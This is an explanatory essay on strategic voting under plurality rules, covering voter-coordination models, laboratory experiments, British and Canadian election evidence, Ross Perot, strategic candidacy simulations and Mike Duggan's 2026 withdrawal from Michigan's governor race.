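Myatt finds that only some voters desert a trailing candidate. This seems to conflict with Fey's result, but Myatt's model has no public information. In the model, two challengers face a disliked candidate who has a fixed share of the vote and loses only if enough of the remaining voters back the same challenger. Each voter knows her own preference and has some private evidence of how popular the challengers are, as if she had polled a few acquaintances. If voters respond sensibly to that evidence, partial desertion is the only equilibrium.

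Some of the trailing challenger's supporters don't vote strategically because strategic voting by others makes them more cautious. Suppose a challenger needs 64% of the votes cast against the disliked candidate, and a voter estimates from conversations that 55% of these voters prefer the first challenger. If everyone else votes sincerely, the first challenger will tie for the lead only if 64% prefer her, and the second only if 36% prefer the first. The voter's estimate is much closer to 64% than to 36%, so she has a strong reason to vote for the first challenger.

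If everyone else is quick to switch to whichever challenger seems to be ahead, a true lead of 53 to 47 might be enough to lift a challenger to 64% of the vote. The voter then has to judge whether 53% or 47% of these voters prefer the first challenger. She can hardly tell which from a few conversations, so she is more inclined to stay with her favorite. Myatt calls this negative feedback. It is the reverse of a bandwagon, in which each person who switches gives the next a better reason to follow.

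Some voters in the model have misleading evidence and desert the stronger challenger for the weaker one, but on balance switching helps the stronger. As private information improves, nearly all the voters who want the disliked candidate to lose come to support whichever challenger is truly more popular among them. With public polls, they can settle on either one. Private information would therefore help Middle against Left only if she were the more popular of the two among the voters who fear Right. The second choices of Right's own supporters make Middle the Condorcet winner, but they don't affect which challenger those voters settle on.

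Myatt estimates that in the 1970 New York Senate race, which Buckley won, Ottinger might have received about 32% of the total vote instead of 37% if everyone had voted sincerely. This assumes that each voter knew as much as she would have learned from polling 25 people. On that estimate, strategic voting raised Ottinger's share by about five percentage points, which was not enough for him to win.

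Myatt shows that if a public poll is precise enough compared with voters' private impressions, voters again coordinate completely behind the challenger it favors, even though the poll still contains some error. Myatt and Fey therefore disagree mostly about how much information voters share, which probably varies from one election to another. During the 1997 British general election, pollsters conducted 47 nationwide polls but only 29 in individual constituencies, covering 26 of the 659. Most voters had no poll of their own race, whereas voters in a presidential election may see dozens.

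British voters were often wrong about their local race. In a 1997 survey that Myatt cites, 68.5% of those who expected their party to come second locally saw it come third. Roughly half of those whose party came third had expected it to come second. One explanation is that people talk mostly to people like themselves. If a fifth of the variation in preferences lies between communities, a voter who talks endlessly with people in one community learns no more than they would from a random sample of five people from the whole constituency.

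Using that assumption, Myatt estimated the effect of strategic voting in 270 English constituencies where the Conservatives had won between a third and half of the votes cast for the three main parties. About 26% of those who preferred the trailing challenger and correctly understood the race would have switched, close to a separate survey-based estimate of 24.4%. By this estimate, the Conservatives lost 47 seats because of the switching. Other assumptions about communities give estimates from 18 to 77 seats, and Myatt treats the results as only indicative. The estimates also assume that all Labour and Liberal Democrat supporters ranked the Conservatives last, which was not true of many Liberal Democrats.

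Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2015) used laboratory elections to test how uncertainty affects voting. Most participants voted sincerely when they were unsure how preferences were distributed in the electorate. When they knew the distribution, they concentrated their votes on one candidate, who almost always won.

### Polls and past results in the laboratory

Economists can study these beliefs more directly by paying people according to who wins. Forsythe, Rietz, Myerson and Weber (1996) did this with students at the University of Iowa in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections*. Each electorate had 14 voters, and everyone could see the full table of payments.

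| Voters' favorite | Number of voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 4 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| Green | 4 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| Blue | 6 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue would lose a two-way race against either rival by eight votes to six. But if everyone votes sincerely, Blue wins with six votes, because the majority splits four and four. The majority can't tell from the payments whether to unite behind Orange or Green.

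Each group held eight elections in a row with the same voters and payments. Some groups took a non-binding poll before each election. Under plurality, Blue won 26% of the 48 elections without polls and 20% of the 48 with them, counting a tie for first as a share of a victory. With so few sessions, the difference was not statistically significant. *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1993) reported earlier experiments with a similarly split majority, in which polls significantly reduced the number of victories for the candidate the majority disliked.

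The majority used polls to decide which candidate to support. In 44 of the 48 polls taken before plurality elections in the later experiment, either Orange or Green was ahead of the other, and the one ahead won or tied for first in 41 of those 44 elections. In the other four polls Orange and Green were level. The majority then split its votes, and Blue won three of the elections and tied for first in the fourth.

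Past results could serve the same purpose. In three of the six groups that voted without polls, either Orange or Green established itself in an early election and won all the later ones. Even ballot order could be enough, since the majority candidate listed first usually won in the 1993 experiments. When those groups had polls, the two majority candidates often took turns winning, so voters could also use polls to share the benefits.

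Voters could manipulate a group's shared history. In one group without polls, Green had become the majority's usual choice. Several of Blue's supporters then voted for Orange, which made Orange look viable again. Some of Orange's supporters, who had been voting for Green, went back to voting for Orange, and Blue tied with Green for first in each of the next two elections.

Orange and Green were equally good for the electorate as a whole, so these experiments didn't test whether voters would abandon a consensus candidate for someone worse. But the majority's choice often depended on a small lead in a poll of 14 people or on the candidates' positions on the ballot, neither of which has much to do with a candidate's merits.

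Tyszler and Schram (2015), in *Information and strategic voting*, varied what voters knew and how much they liked their second choice. Their 288 participants formed 24 electorates of 12, and each electorate held 40 plurality elections. Before each election, a computer randomly gave each voter one of three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. A voter earned 10 points if her favorite won and 1 point if her last choice did. Her second choice was worth 3 points in half of the electorates and 8 in the other half. Half of the electorates in each group learned exactly how many voters had each ranking.

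| Value of second choice | Strategic votes without information | Strategic votes with information |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5% | 17% |
| 8 points | 19% | 25% |

Information about other voters clearly increased strategic voting when the second choice was worth 3 points, but the increase at 8 points was not statistically significant. A voter whose second choice is worth 8 points has more reason to vote strategically, because she gives up only 2 points by settling for it and gains 7 if doing so keeps out her last choice. Many such voters compromised even when they knew nothing about other voters. Among informed voters, those whose favorite had the fewest supporters voted strategically more often than sincerely.

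When voters had information, the candidate with the most first choices won 93–96% of elections, compared with 72–88% without it. Tyszler and Schram regard this as a success for polls because the largest group gets its first choice. But the voters' rankings usually produced a cycle, so there was seldom a Condorcet winner for the polls to help or harm. In an electorate like Purple's, Red has the most first choices.

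### When voters move as groups

*Political Competition and Strategic Voting in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Bernhardt, Krasa and Squintani, 2023) presents a model that is more hopeful for centrists. Its voters care about both whom they vote for and who wins. They can form a coalition and agree to vote for their second choice if every member expects to be better off than if they had all voted for their favorites. Members keep the agreement because they would feel guilty about leaving the others to vote strategically without them. Some voters are partisans, who always vote for their own party and never join a coalition.

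In a hypothetical election, the left's candidate is at −1, the centrist at 0 and the right's candidate at 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The 100 non-partisan voters are spread evenly along the scale, and the left also has 30 partisans. If everyone votes sincerely, the left gets 55 votes, the right 40 and the centrist 35. Bernhardt and colleagues call these totals the candidates' base support.

A voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate is the square of the distance between them. Suppose the candidate she votes for makes up 6/7 of her overall dissatisfaction and the winner makes up 1/7. A voter at 0.5 is very close to the right's candidate. If she votes for him and the left wins, her dissatisfaction is

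6/7 × 0.1² + 1/7 × 1.5² ≈ 0.33.

If she joins a group whose votes elect the centrist, it is 0.5², or 0.25, so she is willing to join. The 25 voters between 0.2 and 0.7 would all be willing to join, and the centrist needs only 21 of them. If all 25 join, the centrist wins with 60 votes to the left's 55 and the right's 15.

The centrist started in last place and won because the right's moderate supporters switched to the centrist to stop the left. The further the left's candidate is from their own views, the more willing they are to switch. But the centrist can't be too far behind. If the left had 35 partisans instead of 30, its 60 votes would match the most the centrist could get, and it would win with everyone voting sincerely. The more voters care about supporting their favorite, the smaller the deficit a centrist can make up.

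With only 20 left partisans, the left starts with 45 votes, the right with 40 and the centrist with 35. The left would lose if at least 11 of the right's supporters switched to the centrist, or if at least six of the centrist's right-leaning supporters switched to the right. Each group would be willing to switch if it expected the other not to, and Bernhardt and colleagues leave open which outcome occurs.

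A centrist who starts in first place is safer but can still lose. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone votes sincerely and she wins. If all three candidates are close, there may be another in which some of her left-leaning supporters sometimes vote for the left candidate because they fear the right will win, while some of her right-leaning supporters do the reverse. Either rival can then win, and the result may be worse for every voter. B loses for the same reason when the race is between A and C.

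The optimistic results depend on groups that can keep their agreements and know each candidate's base support. In real elections, such groups sometimes have organizers. In 2008, a Canadian software engineer set up the Strategic Voting Project to steer progressive voters in each district toward whichever party, the Liberals or the New Democrats, had the better chance of beating the Conservatives.

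### Does fear favor established parties?

Voters who fear one large party often turn to the other, but their fear can also help a smaller party, because they want whichever candidate can stop the one they fear. Myatt estimates that strategic voting in Britain's 1997 election caused the Conservatives, who had governed for 18 years, to lose 36 seats to Labour and 11 to the Liberal Democrats, the smallest of the three main parties. Where the Liberal Democrats seemed better placed than Labour to beat the Conservatives, strategic voting hurt both larger parties.

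A good previous result doesn't guarantee that voters will keep seeing a party as viable. The New Democrats entered the 2015 Canadian election campaign as the official opposition, with the Liberals in third place. Bernhardt and colleagues cite research showing that the New Democrats fell from 37% to 20% in the polls during the last two months, with two-thirds of the fall in the last month. The Liberals won a majority of seats, which Bernhardt and colleagues attribute to this shift. Some voters may have come to like the Liberals better during the campaign, so strategic voting may not explain the whole fall. The Liberals had also governed Canada for most of the twentieth century, so the case shows voters moving quickly between established parties, which is easier than moving to a new one.

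Established parties have an advantage when voters lack better information, because their last result is public and everyone knows that everyone else remembers it. A familiar party label might also give voters a candidate to rally behind before the first poll comes out. The Iowa experiments support the claim about past results, but they provide no evidence about party labels because their candidates were identified only by color. They also suggest that a majority is most likely to split when it has no past elections to rely on. With polls, Blue won six plurality elections outright, and five of those wins came in a group's first or second election.

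## How often voters desert a preferred candidate in plurality elections

In theory, all 60 of B's supporters could desert her if voters see the race as one between A and C. In recent British elections, however, only about four in ten voters with a reason to abandon their favorite party did so. Those who did made up about a tenth of all voters.

### How researchers detect a desertion

A plurality ballot doesn't show whether the voter preferred another candidate, but surveys can ask. The British Election Study, a long-running academic survey, asks people why they voted as they did, and one possible answer is that they really preferred a party with no chance of winning locally. Before the 2024 general election, about one in five voters told the pollster YouGov that they were voting tactically (the usual British word for strategically), according to the polling site Europe Elects (2024).

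Researchers can also compare what people think of the parties with how they vote. Respondents to the British Election Study rate how much they like each party from 0 to 10, and how likely each is to win their constituency from 0 to 100. In *From strategic voters to strategic options*, Fieldhouse and Fisher (2026) use these ratings for the elections of 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2024. They count a vote as strategic if it goes to a "strategic option", a party that the voter likes less than her favorite but considers better placed to defeat one she likes even less.

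Suppose a voter rates how much she likes each party, giving the Greens 10, Labour 7, the Conservatives 2 and the right-wing party Reform UK 0. She rates Labour's chance of winning at 50, the Conservatives' at 40, the Greens' at 5 and Reform's at 0. Labour is her strategic option. Fieldhouse and Fisher also count "insurance" votes as strategic. In these, a voter whose favorite is in second place backs a tolerable leading party to prevent a worse party from winning from third.

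The two methods often disagree about the same person. Of those who voted for a strategic option, only 36% said they really preferred a party that couldn't win. Many said they had voted for the best party, although they had rated another one higher. Fieldhouse and Fisher suggest that some people get so used to voting strategically that they stop thinking of it that way. But a voter can also like one party slightly more and still want another to win. Someone who gives the Greens 8 and Labour 7 may sincerely want a Labour member of parliament, and the ratings would then overstate desertion.

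A third method compares a party's election results where it is out of contention with its results in similar places where it has a chance. If it does worse where it is out of contention, the reason may be desertion, but it may also be weaker campaigning, since parties put less effort into seats they expect to lose. Miori and Green, in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* (2025), report that the share of Labour's votes going to losing candidates fell from 50% in 2019 to 22% in 2024. Tactical voting would lower that share, but so would anything else that helped Labour win 209 more seats.

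### Why the overall share is small

Most voters have no reason to desert their favorite party, usually because it is already in the lead or is best placed to stop the one they dislike. Fieldhouse and Fisher found that 28% of voters had at least one strategic option and that 39% of those voters used it, or 10.9% of all votes. The figures are lower if only the three leading parties in each constituency are considered, as in most earlier research.

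| | Three leading parties | All main parties |
|---|---|---|
| Voters with a strategic option | 17.5% | 28% |
| Share of those who used it | about a third | 39% |
| Strategic votes as a share of all votes | 5.7% | 10.9% |

Earlier estimates range from 5% to 20% of all votes under plurality, and from about 30% to 60% of voters with an opportunity.

Strategic votes rose from 6.5% of all votes in 2015 to 14.7% in 2024. The 2024 figure was the highest because more voters had a reason to desert their preferred candidate. About 36% had such a reason that year, up from 26% in 2019, but the share of those voters who deserted fell from 51% to roughly 41%.

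Most strategic voters desert small parties. Nearly half of them (48%) preferred the Greens, so about 5% of all voters deserted that party. The Greens won 6.7% of the vote in 2024, their best result of the four elections. The rate of strategic voting can therefore be modest overall but very high among one party's supporters.

Whether B wins depends on which of the measured desertion rates applies. If 39% of her supporters desert her, 14 of them going to A and 9 to C, she still wins with 37 votes to C's 34 and A's 29. If 51% desert, as in Britain in 2019, C wins with 37 votes to A's 33 and B's 30. B loses her lead when about 42% desert. Her supporters would probably desert at an above-average rate, because most of them like their second choice almost as much as B and detest the third candidate. Still, a candidate with B's level of support could survive a good deal of ordinary strategic voting,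 and a strong result would show everyone that she was viable.

Desertion also depends on who a candidate's supporters are. In *Who votes more strategically?*, Eggers and Vivyan found that older and richer British voters respond more to strategic incentives than younger and poorer ones. A Canadian study, also titled *Who Votes More Strategically?*, found the same for richer and better educated voters, with smaller differences for women and older people. These incentives are tiny. Eggers and Vivyan estimate, as cited by Fieldhouse and Fisher, that no voter in three British elections could expect to gain more than 0.0008 points on a ten-point scale by voting strategically. People who desert a favorite seem to vote as if their ballot will decide the result, and probably don't calculate the chance of a tie.

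### Does hostility make desertion more likely?

Hostility can give a voter a reason to desert her preferred candidate by making her rank last a party she once tolerated. It can also make her more determined to stop a party she already ranked last. Only the second effect would show that the strength of dislike matters even when a voter's ranking and her beliefs about who can win stay the same.

Fieldhouse and Fisher come close to testing this. They found that, among people with a strategic option, the chance of using it varied with how far the option led the voter's favorite, how close it was to the party she opposed, and how much better she liked it than that party. They measured the last as a fraction of the distance between her most and least liked parties. For the Green supporter above, the gap between Labour and the Conservatives is 5 points out of 10, or 0.5. The estimates imply that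 a rise to 0.6 would raise a 39% chance of deserting to about 48%.

The gap reaches 0.6 if either her rating of the Conservatives falls from 2 to 1 or her rating of Labour rises from 7 to 8. The estimate therefore can't separate fear of one party from liking for the other.

Canadian evidence is similarly ambiguous. Daoust and Bol's *Polarization, Partisan Preferences and Strategic Voting* (2018) used surveys that were designed to identify strategic voting and interviewed the same people more than once. It found that supporters of parties with no chance of winning were more likely to vote strategically when the parties in contention were further apart. The paper attributes this to changes in how those supporters felt about both contenders, including greater liking for the contender they liked better. (The abstract says that polarization reduces dislike of the other contender, apparently a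 slip, since that would weaken the motive to desert.) In British elections from 2015 to 2019, third-party supporters were also more inclined to vote strategically if they felt very differently about the two leading local parties. Hale's *Abandon Ship?* (2017) proposed polarization between Labour and the Conservatives as a cause of strategic voting among Liberal Democrats in 2015.

Voters with stronger feelings about the contenders do seem more likely to desert their preferred candidate, contrary to the large-election models in which intensity makes no difference. It is less clear how much of this comes from hostility. Ratings also can't distinguish intense dislike from the hostile identity that Areal measured in Germany. Causation may also run the other way, if people who have decided to vote against a party then talk themselves into disliking it more.

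### Canada's New Democrats in 2025

The New Democratic Party, which is to the left of Canada's Liberals, fell from 17.8% of the vote in 2021 to 6.3% in April 2025. It won seven seats, its worst result ever. The Liberals, under their new leader Mark Carney, took about 44% of the vote to the Conservatives' 41%. The Writ, a newsletter on Canadian elections, compared three pollsters' final surveys and found that the New Democrats had lost about four times as many of their 2021 voters to the Liberals as to the Conservatives.

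Pilon (2025), in *Canada's 2025 Election*, attributes the NDP's collapse to strategic voting by people who feared both Donald Trump's threats to Canadian sovereignty and a Conservative majority under Pierre Poilievre. The Hill Times' *Autopsy on the NDP election flop* rejects that explanation and blames the party's reputation for being bad for the economy.

The timing of the New Democrats' decline fits both strategic voting and a change in preferences. *What is happening to NDP support?* (Coletto 2025) reported that the party had polled between 18% and 20% for much of the previous two years. Its support fell to single digits within weeks of Trump's inauguration in January 2025, while the Liberals recovered and the Conservatives lost their commanding lead, according to Perspectives Journal's *2025 Federal Election Assessments and Observations*. New Democratic supporters already had good reason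 to dread a Conservative government before January, when the Conservatives were far ahead. After that, the Liberals became able to prevent one. But the Liberals also had a new leader and a new issue, so some New Democratic supporters may have come to like them better.

Voters' stated motives don't separate fear of one party from preference for another. In a survey for Environics Institute's *Ballot Questions* (2025), 29% of Liberal voters named Canada–US relations as their most important issue, 17% said they liked the party's leader, and 11% said they disliked another party's leader. The polling firm Leger's *Post-Campaign Survey* (2025) found that 55% of Liberal voters named tariffs, Trump or American aggression. A Liberal voter who worried about Trump may have thought Carney the best person to deal with him, or may have preferred the New Democrats but voted Liberal for fear of how Poilievre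 would handle him.

Most Liberal voters had not come from the New Democrats. If about four-fifths of the 11.5 points the New Democrats lost went to the Liberals, former New Democrat voters made up about a fifth of the Liberal vote. The 11% of Liberal voters who disliked another leader could include anywhere from none to half of these switchers.

The New Democrats had not won back their lost voters a year later. Leger (2026) put the party at 6% in March 2026, with the Liberals at 48%. This suggests that many of those voters had changed their preferences, though a poll that asks how people would vote can also pick up strategic intentions.

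The New Democrats were probably not a consensus choice. If 12 points of the Liberals' 44 came from people who still liked the New Democrats best, which is a generous assumption, sincere support would have been about 41% for the Conservatives, 32% for the Liberals and 18% for the New Democrats. To beat the Liberals head-to-head, the New Democrats would have needed about two-thirds of Conservative voters to prefer them to the Liberals, even though the Liberals stand between the other two parties. Some Conservatives may have disliked the governing party enough for that, but the polls on how and why voters switched parties don't show it. The Liberals were more likely to be the Condorcet winner, since nearly all their voters and most New Democrats presumably preferred them to the Conservatives. If so, fear of the Conservatives helped the consensus party.

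A particular constituency can show the reverse of the national pattern. If the New Democrat was best placed to beat the Conservative there, voters who followed national polls and switched to the Liberal could have deserted a local consensus candidate and let the Conservative win.

### Tactical voting in Britain in 2024

Labour won 411 of Britain's 650 seats in 2024 with just under 34% of the vote. The centrist Liberal Democrats' vote share rose only from 11.5% to 12.2%, but they went from 11 seats to 72. Shortly before the election was called, only about 10% of people approved of the Conservative government's performance.

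Miori and Green compared the party people rated highest during the campaign with the party they later said they had voted for. Liberal Democrat supporters who thought their local race was between Labour and the Conservatives often voted Labour, especially if they thought it was close. Labour supporters likewise often voted Liberal Democrat where that party seemed to be the main challenger. Green supporters were more likely to vote Green when they thought Labour was safely ahead of the Conservatives.

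By contrast, few Conservative or Reform UK supporters switched to the other party to stop Labour, even when they thought their own could not win locally. Yet 52% of those who liked the Conservatives best ranked Reform second. Among Reform's supporters, 72% ranked the Conservatives second and only about 6% ranked Labour second. The Conservatives had warned of a Labour "supermajority", apparently with little effect. Perhaps Reform's supporters wanted to punish the Conservatives more than they wanted to stop Labour, or thought a Labour government was certain.

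Some tactical voters must have misjudged their local race. In the survey, 16.5% of respondents thought Labour and the Liberal Democrats were the two front-runners in their constituency, but only 1.3% lived in a constituency where this was true. Among Liberal Democrat supporters who saw the race this way, voting Labour was more common when Labour seemed safe, which is the reverse of what we would expect from strategic voters. They may have wanted to back a winner, or people who already intended to vote Labour may have overestimated its chances.

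Whether desertion hurt a consensus candidate depended on the constituency. Suppose Labour supporters prefer the Liberal Democrat to the Conservative, and Conservative supporters prefer the Liberal Democrat to Labour. If the Liberal Democrat is the main challenger to a Conservative, tactical votes from Labour supporters help elect the Liberal Democrat, who is the Condorcet winner. If Labour is the main challenger, the Liberal Democrat is in Purple's position, liked well enough by both sides but the first choice of few. Tactical votes for Labour then reduce the Liberal Democrat's vote further, but the Liberal Democrat would probably have lost anyway.

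Across the four elections that Fieldhouse and Fisher studied, these gains and losses nearly balanced. The Liberal Democrats were the favorite of 20% of strategic voters and received 17% of strategic votes. The Greens lost far more support than they gained, but the survey results don't show that Conservative or Reform supporters preferred them to Labour. The Greens look like a smaller party with many sympathizers on one side of politics, not a consensus choice.

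LabourList's *Tactical voting helped Labour to win, but it can't rely on it* (2025) argues that British politics has fragmented further since 2024. With more parties in contention, voters may find it harder to coordinate at the next election because they can't easily tell which party can stop the one they fear.

### The British Liberals and Ross Perot

The Liberals and their successors stand between Britain's two large parties, so they have long been the obvious British example of a consensus party that plurality voting may exclude. Their strongest modern result came in 1983, when an alliance of Liberals and Social Democrats won 25.4% of the vote but only 23 seats. The Conservatives won 42.4% of the vote and Labour 27.6%.

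If those votes were sincere, the Alliance would have needed about 53% of Conservative voters to beat Labour in a national head-to-head vote, and about 81% of Labour voters to beat the Conservatives. Both figures would be lower if some Labour or Conservative voters actually preferred the Alliance. A party that was the second choice of nearly all Labour and Conservative voters would easily meet both conditions. The election result therefore makes the claim plausible but can't confirm it, because the ballots didn't record second choices. Even a national majority over each rival wouldn't show which party was the Condorcet winner in any particular constituency.

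By 2024, Reform UK had replaced the Liberal Democrats as the second choice of most Conservatives. The Liberal Democrats could still have been Condorcet winners, because a Conservative who ranks Reform second, the Liberal Democrats third and Labour fourth still counts for the Liberal Democrats against Labour. A table of second choices wouldn't show that preference, so testing whether the Liberal Democrats were Condorcet winners requires full rankings or direct comparisons between each pair of parties.

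Ross Perot, a businessman who ran for US president as an independent in 1992, is a more doubtful case. He led some national polls in June, left the race in July and returned in October. He finished with 18.9% of the vote and won no state, while Bill Clinton received 43.0% and George H. W. Bush 37.4%. If everyone voted sincerely, Perot would have needed the support of about 82% of Bush's voters to beat Clinton head-to-head, or about 72% of Clinton's voters to beat Bush.

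Strategic desertion would reduce the share of the other candidates' voters that Perot needed. If one in ten of Clinton's and Bush's voters liked Perot best, he would have needed about two-thirds of Bush's remaining supporters to beat Clinton and 59% of Clinton's to beat Bush. Those are still large majorities of people who had chosen a major-party candidate. Perot's lead in June is also weak evidence, because a lead in a three-way poll is not a head-to-head victory, and his withdrawal may have changed how much people liked him as well as whether they thought he could win. The popular vote alone cannot establish whether he was a Condorcet winner.

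Pollsters seldom test a candidate they consider hopeless against each rival in turn, except where a runoff is possible, as in France in 2007. The official count doesn't provide these comparisons either, as B's zero votes showed. The scarcity of proven cases is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare. Supporters of almost any defeated centrist can also claim that their candidate was unfairly denied victory, and the claim is hard to disprove without these comparisons.

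Surveys like the British Election Study partly solve this problem because respondents rate all the main parties, regardless of each party's chances. Researchers can compare those ratings two parties at a time to see which one more people prefer. But many voters give two parties the same score, and a national party's rating may differ from what people think of its local candidate. A little-known candidate may also get lukewarm ratings because the press thought the candidate couldn't win and gave them no coverage.

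Ballots provide even less evidence of desertion when a candidate withdraws before election day, because they can't show how many people would have stayed with the candidate. In Israel's 1999 election for prime minister, for example, the Center Party's Yitzhak Mordechai was running third when he withdrew the day before the vote (Stephenson, Aldrich and Blais 2018, *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting*).

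## How fear of splitting the vote keeps candidates out

A candidate may decide not to run because she expects her supporters to desert her, or because she expects them to stay with her and so help elect the rival she likes least. In either case, no one can tell from the ballots how she would have done.

The 480-ballot election shows how a Condorcet winner can be in this position. If all three candidates run under plurality and everyone votes sincerely, C comes last and A wins. If C stays out, B beats A 240 to 230, as in the final round under instant runoff. If C prefers B to A, she gets a better result by not running, even though most voters prefer her to either of them.

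B could stay out instead, and C would then beat A by 250 to 220. Suppose A is certain to run, and B and C each get 10 points for winning, 6 if the other wins and 0 if A wins.

| | C runs | C stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **B runs** | A wins (B gets 0, C gets 0) | B wins (B gets 10, C gets 6) |
| **B stays out** | C wins (B gets 6, C gets 10) | A wins (B gets 0, C gets 0) |

B and C both want exactly one of them to run, and each would rather be the one who does. A race between A and B is stable because C would make A win by joining it. A race between A and C is stable for the same reason. But if B is already the nominee of an established party, she is unlikely to withdraw, so C gets 0 points if she runs and 6 if she stays out. C also comes last in polls of first choices, so people who want to stop A will probably ask C to withdraw rather than B.

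If voters may vote strategically, C's candidacy can end in three ways. She wins if enough of B's supporters switch to her. B wins if enough of C's own supporters desert her. Otherwise A wins. Suppose running also costs C 1 point in money and effort. She then gets 9 points if she wins, 5 if B wins and −1 if A wins, compared with 6 for staying out. If she is sure that voters will desert her for B, she saves herself the cost. If she sees a 10% chance that running will elect A, and a chance p that she will win, she should run only if

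9p + 5(0.9 − p) − 0.1 > 6,

which requires p to be above 40%. If she dreads A so much that A's victory is worth −10 to her instead of 0, p must be above 65%. Blame has the same effect as dread. A candidate who doesn't much mind A may still not want people to remember her as the person who put A in office.

A Condorcet method would remove this problem. In *New Results on Equilibria in Strategic Candidacy*, Lang, Maudet and colleagues (2013) study elections in which voters are sincere and candidates decide whether to run. They show that if there is a Condorcet winner and the rule always elects her when she runs, a set of candidates is stable exactly when it includes her. If she is running, nobody can change the result by joining or leaving, and if she isn't, she can win by joining. Plurality gives no such guarantee, as the race between A and B shows. In one of their examples, with four potential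 candidates and 13 voters, plurality has no stable set at all, because some candidate always wants to join or leave.

### How often plurality rewards a withdrawal

In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) defines strategic exit as a losing candidate leaving a race so that someone she prefers will win. He used computer simulations to estimate how often candidates have this opportunity under different voting rules. The program placed 99 voters and several candidates at random in a four-dimensional space representing political issues. Voters and candidates preferred candidates who were closer to them, so each candidate liked herself best. Everyone voted sincerely. The program then checked whether any losing candidate's exit would elect someone she liked better than the original winner.

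An earlier version, Green-Armytage (2011), also titled *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, gives the full results. The table shows the share of simulated elections in which at least one losing candidate had a reason to leave the race. Minimax is a Condorcet method that, when there is a cycle, elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest.

| Candidates | Plurality | Two-round runoff | Instant runoff | Minimax |
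|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 9.3% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 35.6% | 17.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 54.6% | 44.8% | 29.8% | 1.3% |
| 35 | 65.4% | 64.9% | 64.0% | 2.2% |

With three candidates, candidates had a reason to leave the race about six times as often under plurality as under instant runoff. With seven, they had one more than three times as often. With 35, the rates were almost equal, but few elections have that many serious contenders. The gap between the rules was wider when several candidates could leave together. In elections with 29 voters and seven candidates, groups had a reason to leave in 54.5% of cases under plurality and 15.6% under instant runoff.

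Plurality rarely gives a candidate who can't win a reason to join a race in order to change the winner. With two candidates running and a third considering it, this incentive arose in only 0.1% of the simulated elections. Plurality therefore gives losing candidates much more incentive to leave a race than to join one. Green-Armytage suggests that strategic exit and compromising together may explain much of Duverger's law.

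These figures do not measure how often a consensus candidate stays out. The 480-ballot election would count as strategic exit because both B and C have a reason to leave, but if B is the one who leaves, C stays in and wins. The simulations also leave out strategic voting, which can make a withdrawal unnecessary. If C's supporters would vote for B anyway, B would win whether or not C withdrew.

In the laboratory experiment for *Which Matters Most* (2016), some participants played parties deciding whether to run and others played voters. Parties' decisions to stay out reduced the number of competitors more than strategic voting did, according to the summary in PoliSciData's *Does Party Exit or Strategic Voting Drive Fragmentation?* If real parties behave similarly, surveys of how people vote will miss much of the effect of plurality, because respondents choose only among the parties that decided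 to run.

### How primaries filter out candidates with support in both parties

Green-Armytage explains that like-minded people can avoid splitting their votes by forming a party, choosing one candidate and asking the others to stand aside. American parties organize this strategic exit through primaries, the elections in which they choose their nominees.

But a candidate with support in both parties may not be able to win either primary. Purple, who would beat Red or Blue head-to-head, is the first choice of only 25% of voters. If Purple runs in Red's primary and all of Purple's supporters take part, Red still wins by 45 to 25. In Blue's primary, Blue wins by 30 to 25. Purple's strength in the general election would come from supporters of the other party, who don't vote in that primary. Losing a primary usually ends a campaign, since most states don't let the loser run as an independent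 in the general election.

Fear of the other party can help Purple in a primary. If nominated, Blue would lose to Red by 70 to 30. If three of Blue's 30 supporters realize this and vote for Purple instead, Purple wins the nomination by 28 to 27 and can then beat Red. A primary is therefore most likely to exclude a consensus candidate when the party's voters think their favorite can win, or care more about nominating that favorite than about winning.

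### Mike Duggan's withdrawal in Michigan

Mike Duggan, a Democrat for close to 40 years, was in his third term as mayor of Detroit when he announced that he would run for governor of Michigan as an independent. It was December 2024, soon after Donald Trump had narrowly won the state. Republican primary voters would never have taken Duggan seriously, according to Michigan Public's *The sudden collapse of Mike Duggan’s independent campaign for governor* (2026), but as an independent he could appeal to both parties' voters in the November election.

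For more than a year, Duggan seemed to have a chance. The Detroit Regional Chamber, a business group that had endorsed him, commissioned a poll of 600 voters that ran from January 27 to February 2, 2026 (Daily Press, *Governor's race in a three-way dead heat*, 2026). The poll put Duggan at 30.1%, the Republican congressman John James at 28.9% and the Democratic secretary of state, Jocelyn Benson, at 28.0% (Michigan Business Network, *Detroit Chamber Poll*, 2026).

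The Chamber's next poll, conducted April 28 through May 1 (Mauger, 2026, *New Poll Finds Big Shift in Michigan Governor’s Race*), had Duggan in third place with 23%, behind Benson with 34.2% and James with 29.2% (Lobo, 2026, *New Poll Shows Jocelyn Benson Leading Michigan Governor Race*). A MIRS-Mitchell Research poll conducted in the first week of May put him even lower, at 13% or 14% depending on the Republican candidate (*MIRS-Mitchell Michigan Poll*, 2026).

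Duggan left the race on May 21. He told the Associated Press it would be "very hard to win" because Democrats who would have supported him were rallying against what was happening in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Duggan ends campaign for Michigan governor* (2026). He said Trump's war with Iran and the resulting rise in gas prices had changed the country's mood within 60 days.

In his letter to supporters, *Read Mike Duggan's full message to Michigan below*, Duggan gave two main reasons for leaving the race. He was 11 points behind Benson, and he hadn't been able to raise enough money outside Michigan to compete with the national parties. He thought he could have overcome either problem alone, but not both. The two problems probably made each other worse, since national donors, like voters, tend to avoid candidates they expect to lose. Duggan also wrote that he had entered the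 race to change politics, "not to be a spoiler".

He may have been the Condorcet winner in February. Leaving aside undecided voters and assuming people named their true favorites, he would have beaten James head-to-head if about 48% of Benson's supporters preferred him to James, and Benson if about 46% of James's supporters preferred him to her. A longtime Democrat running between the two parties could plausibly have met both conditions. Based on the Chamber's May poll, he needed 59% of Benson's supporters and 69% of James's, which is harder but not impossible. Both conditions would be harder to meet under the Mitchell poll's numbers.

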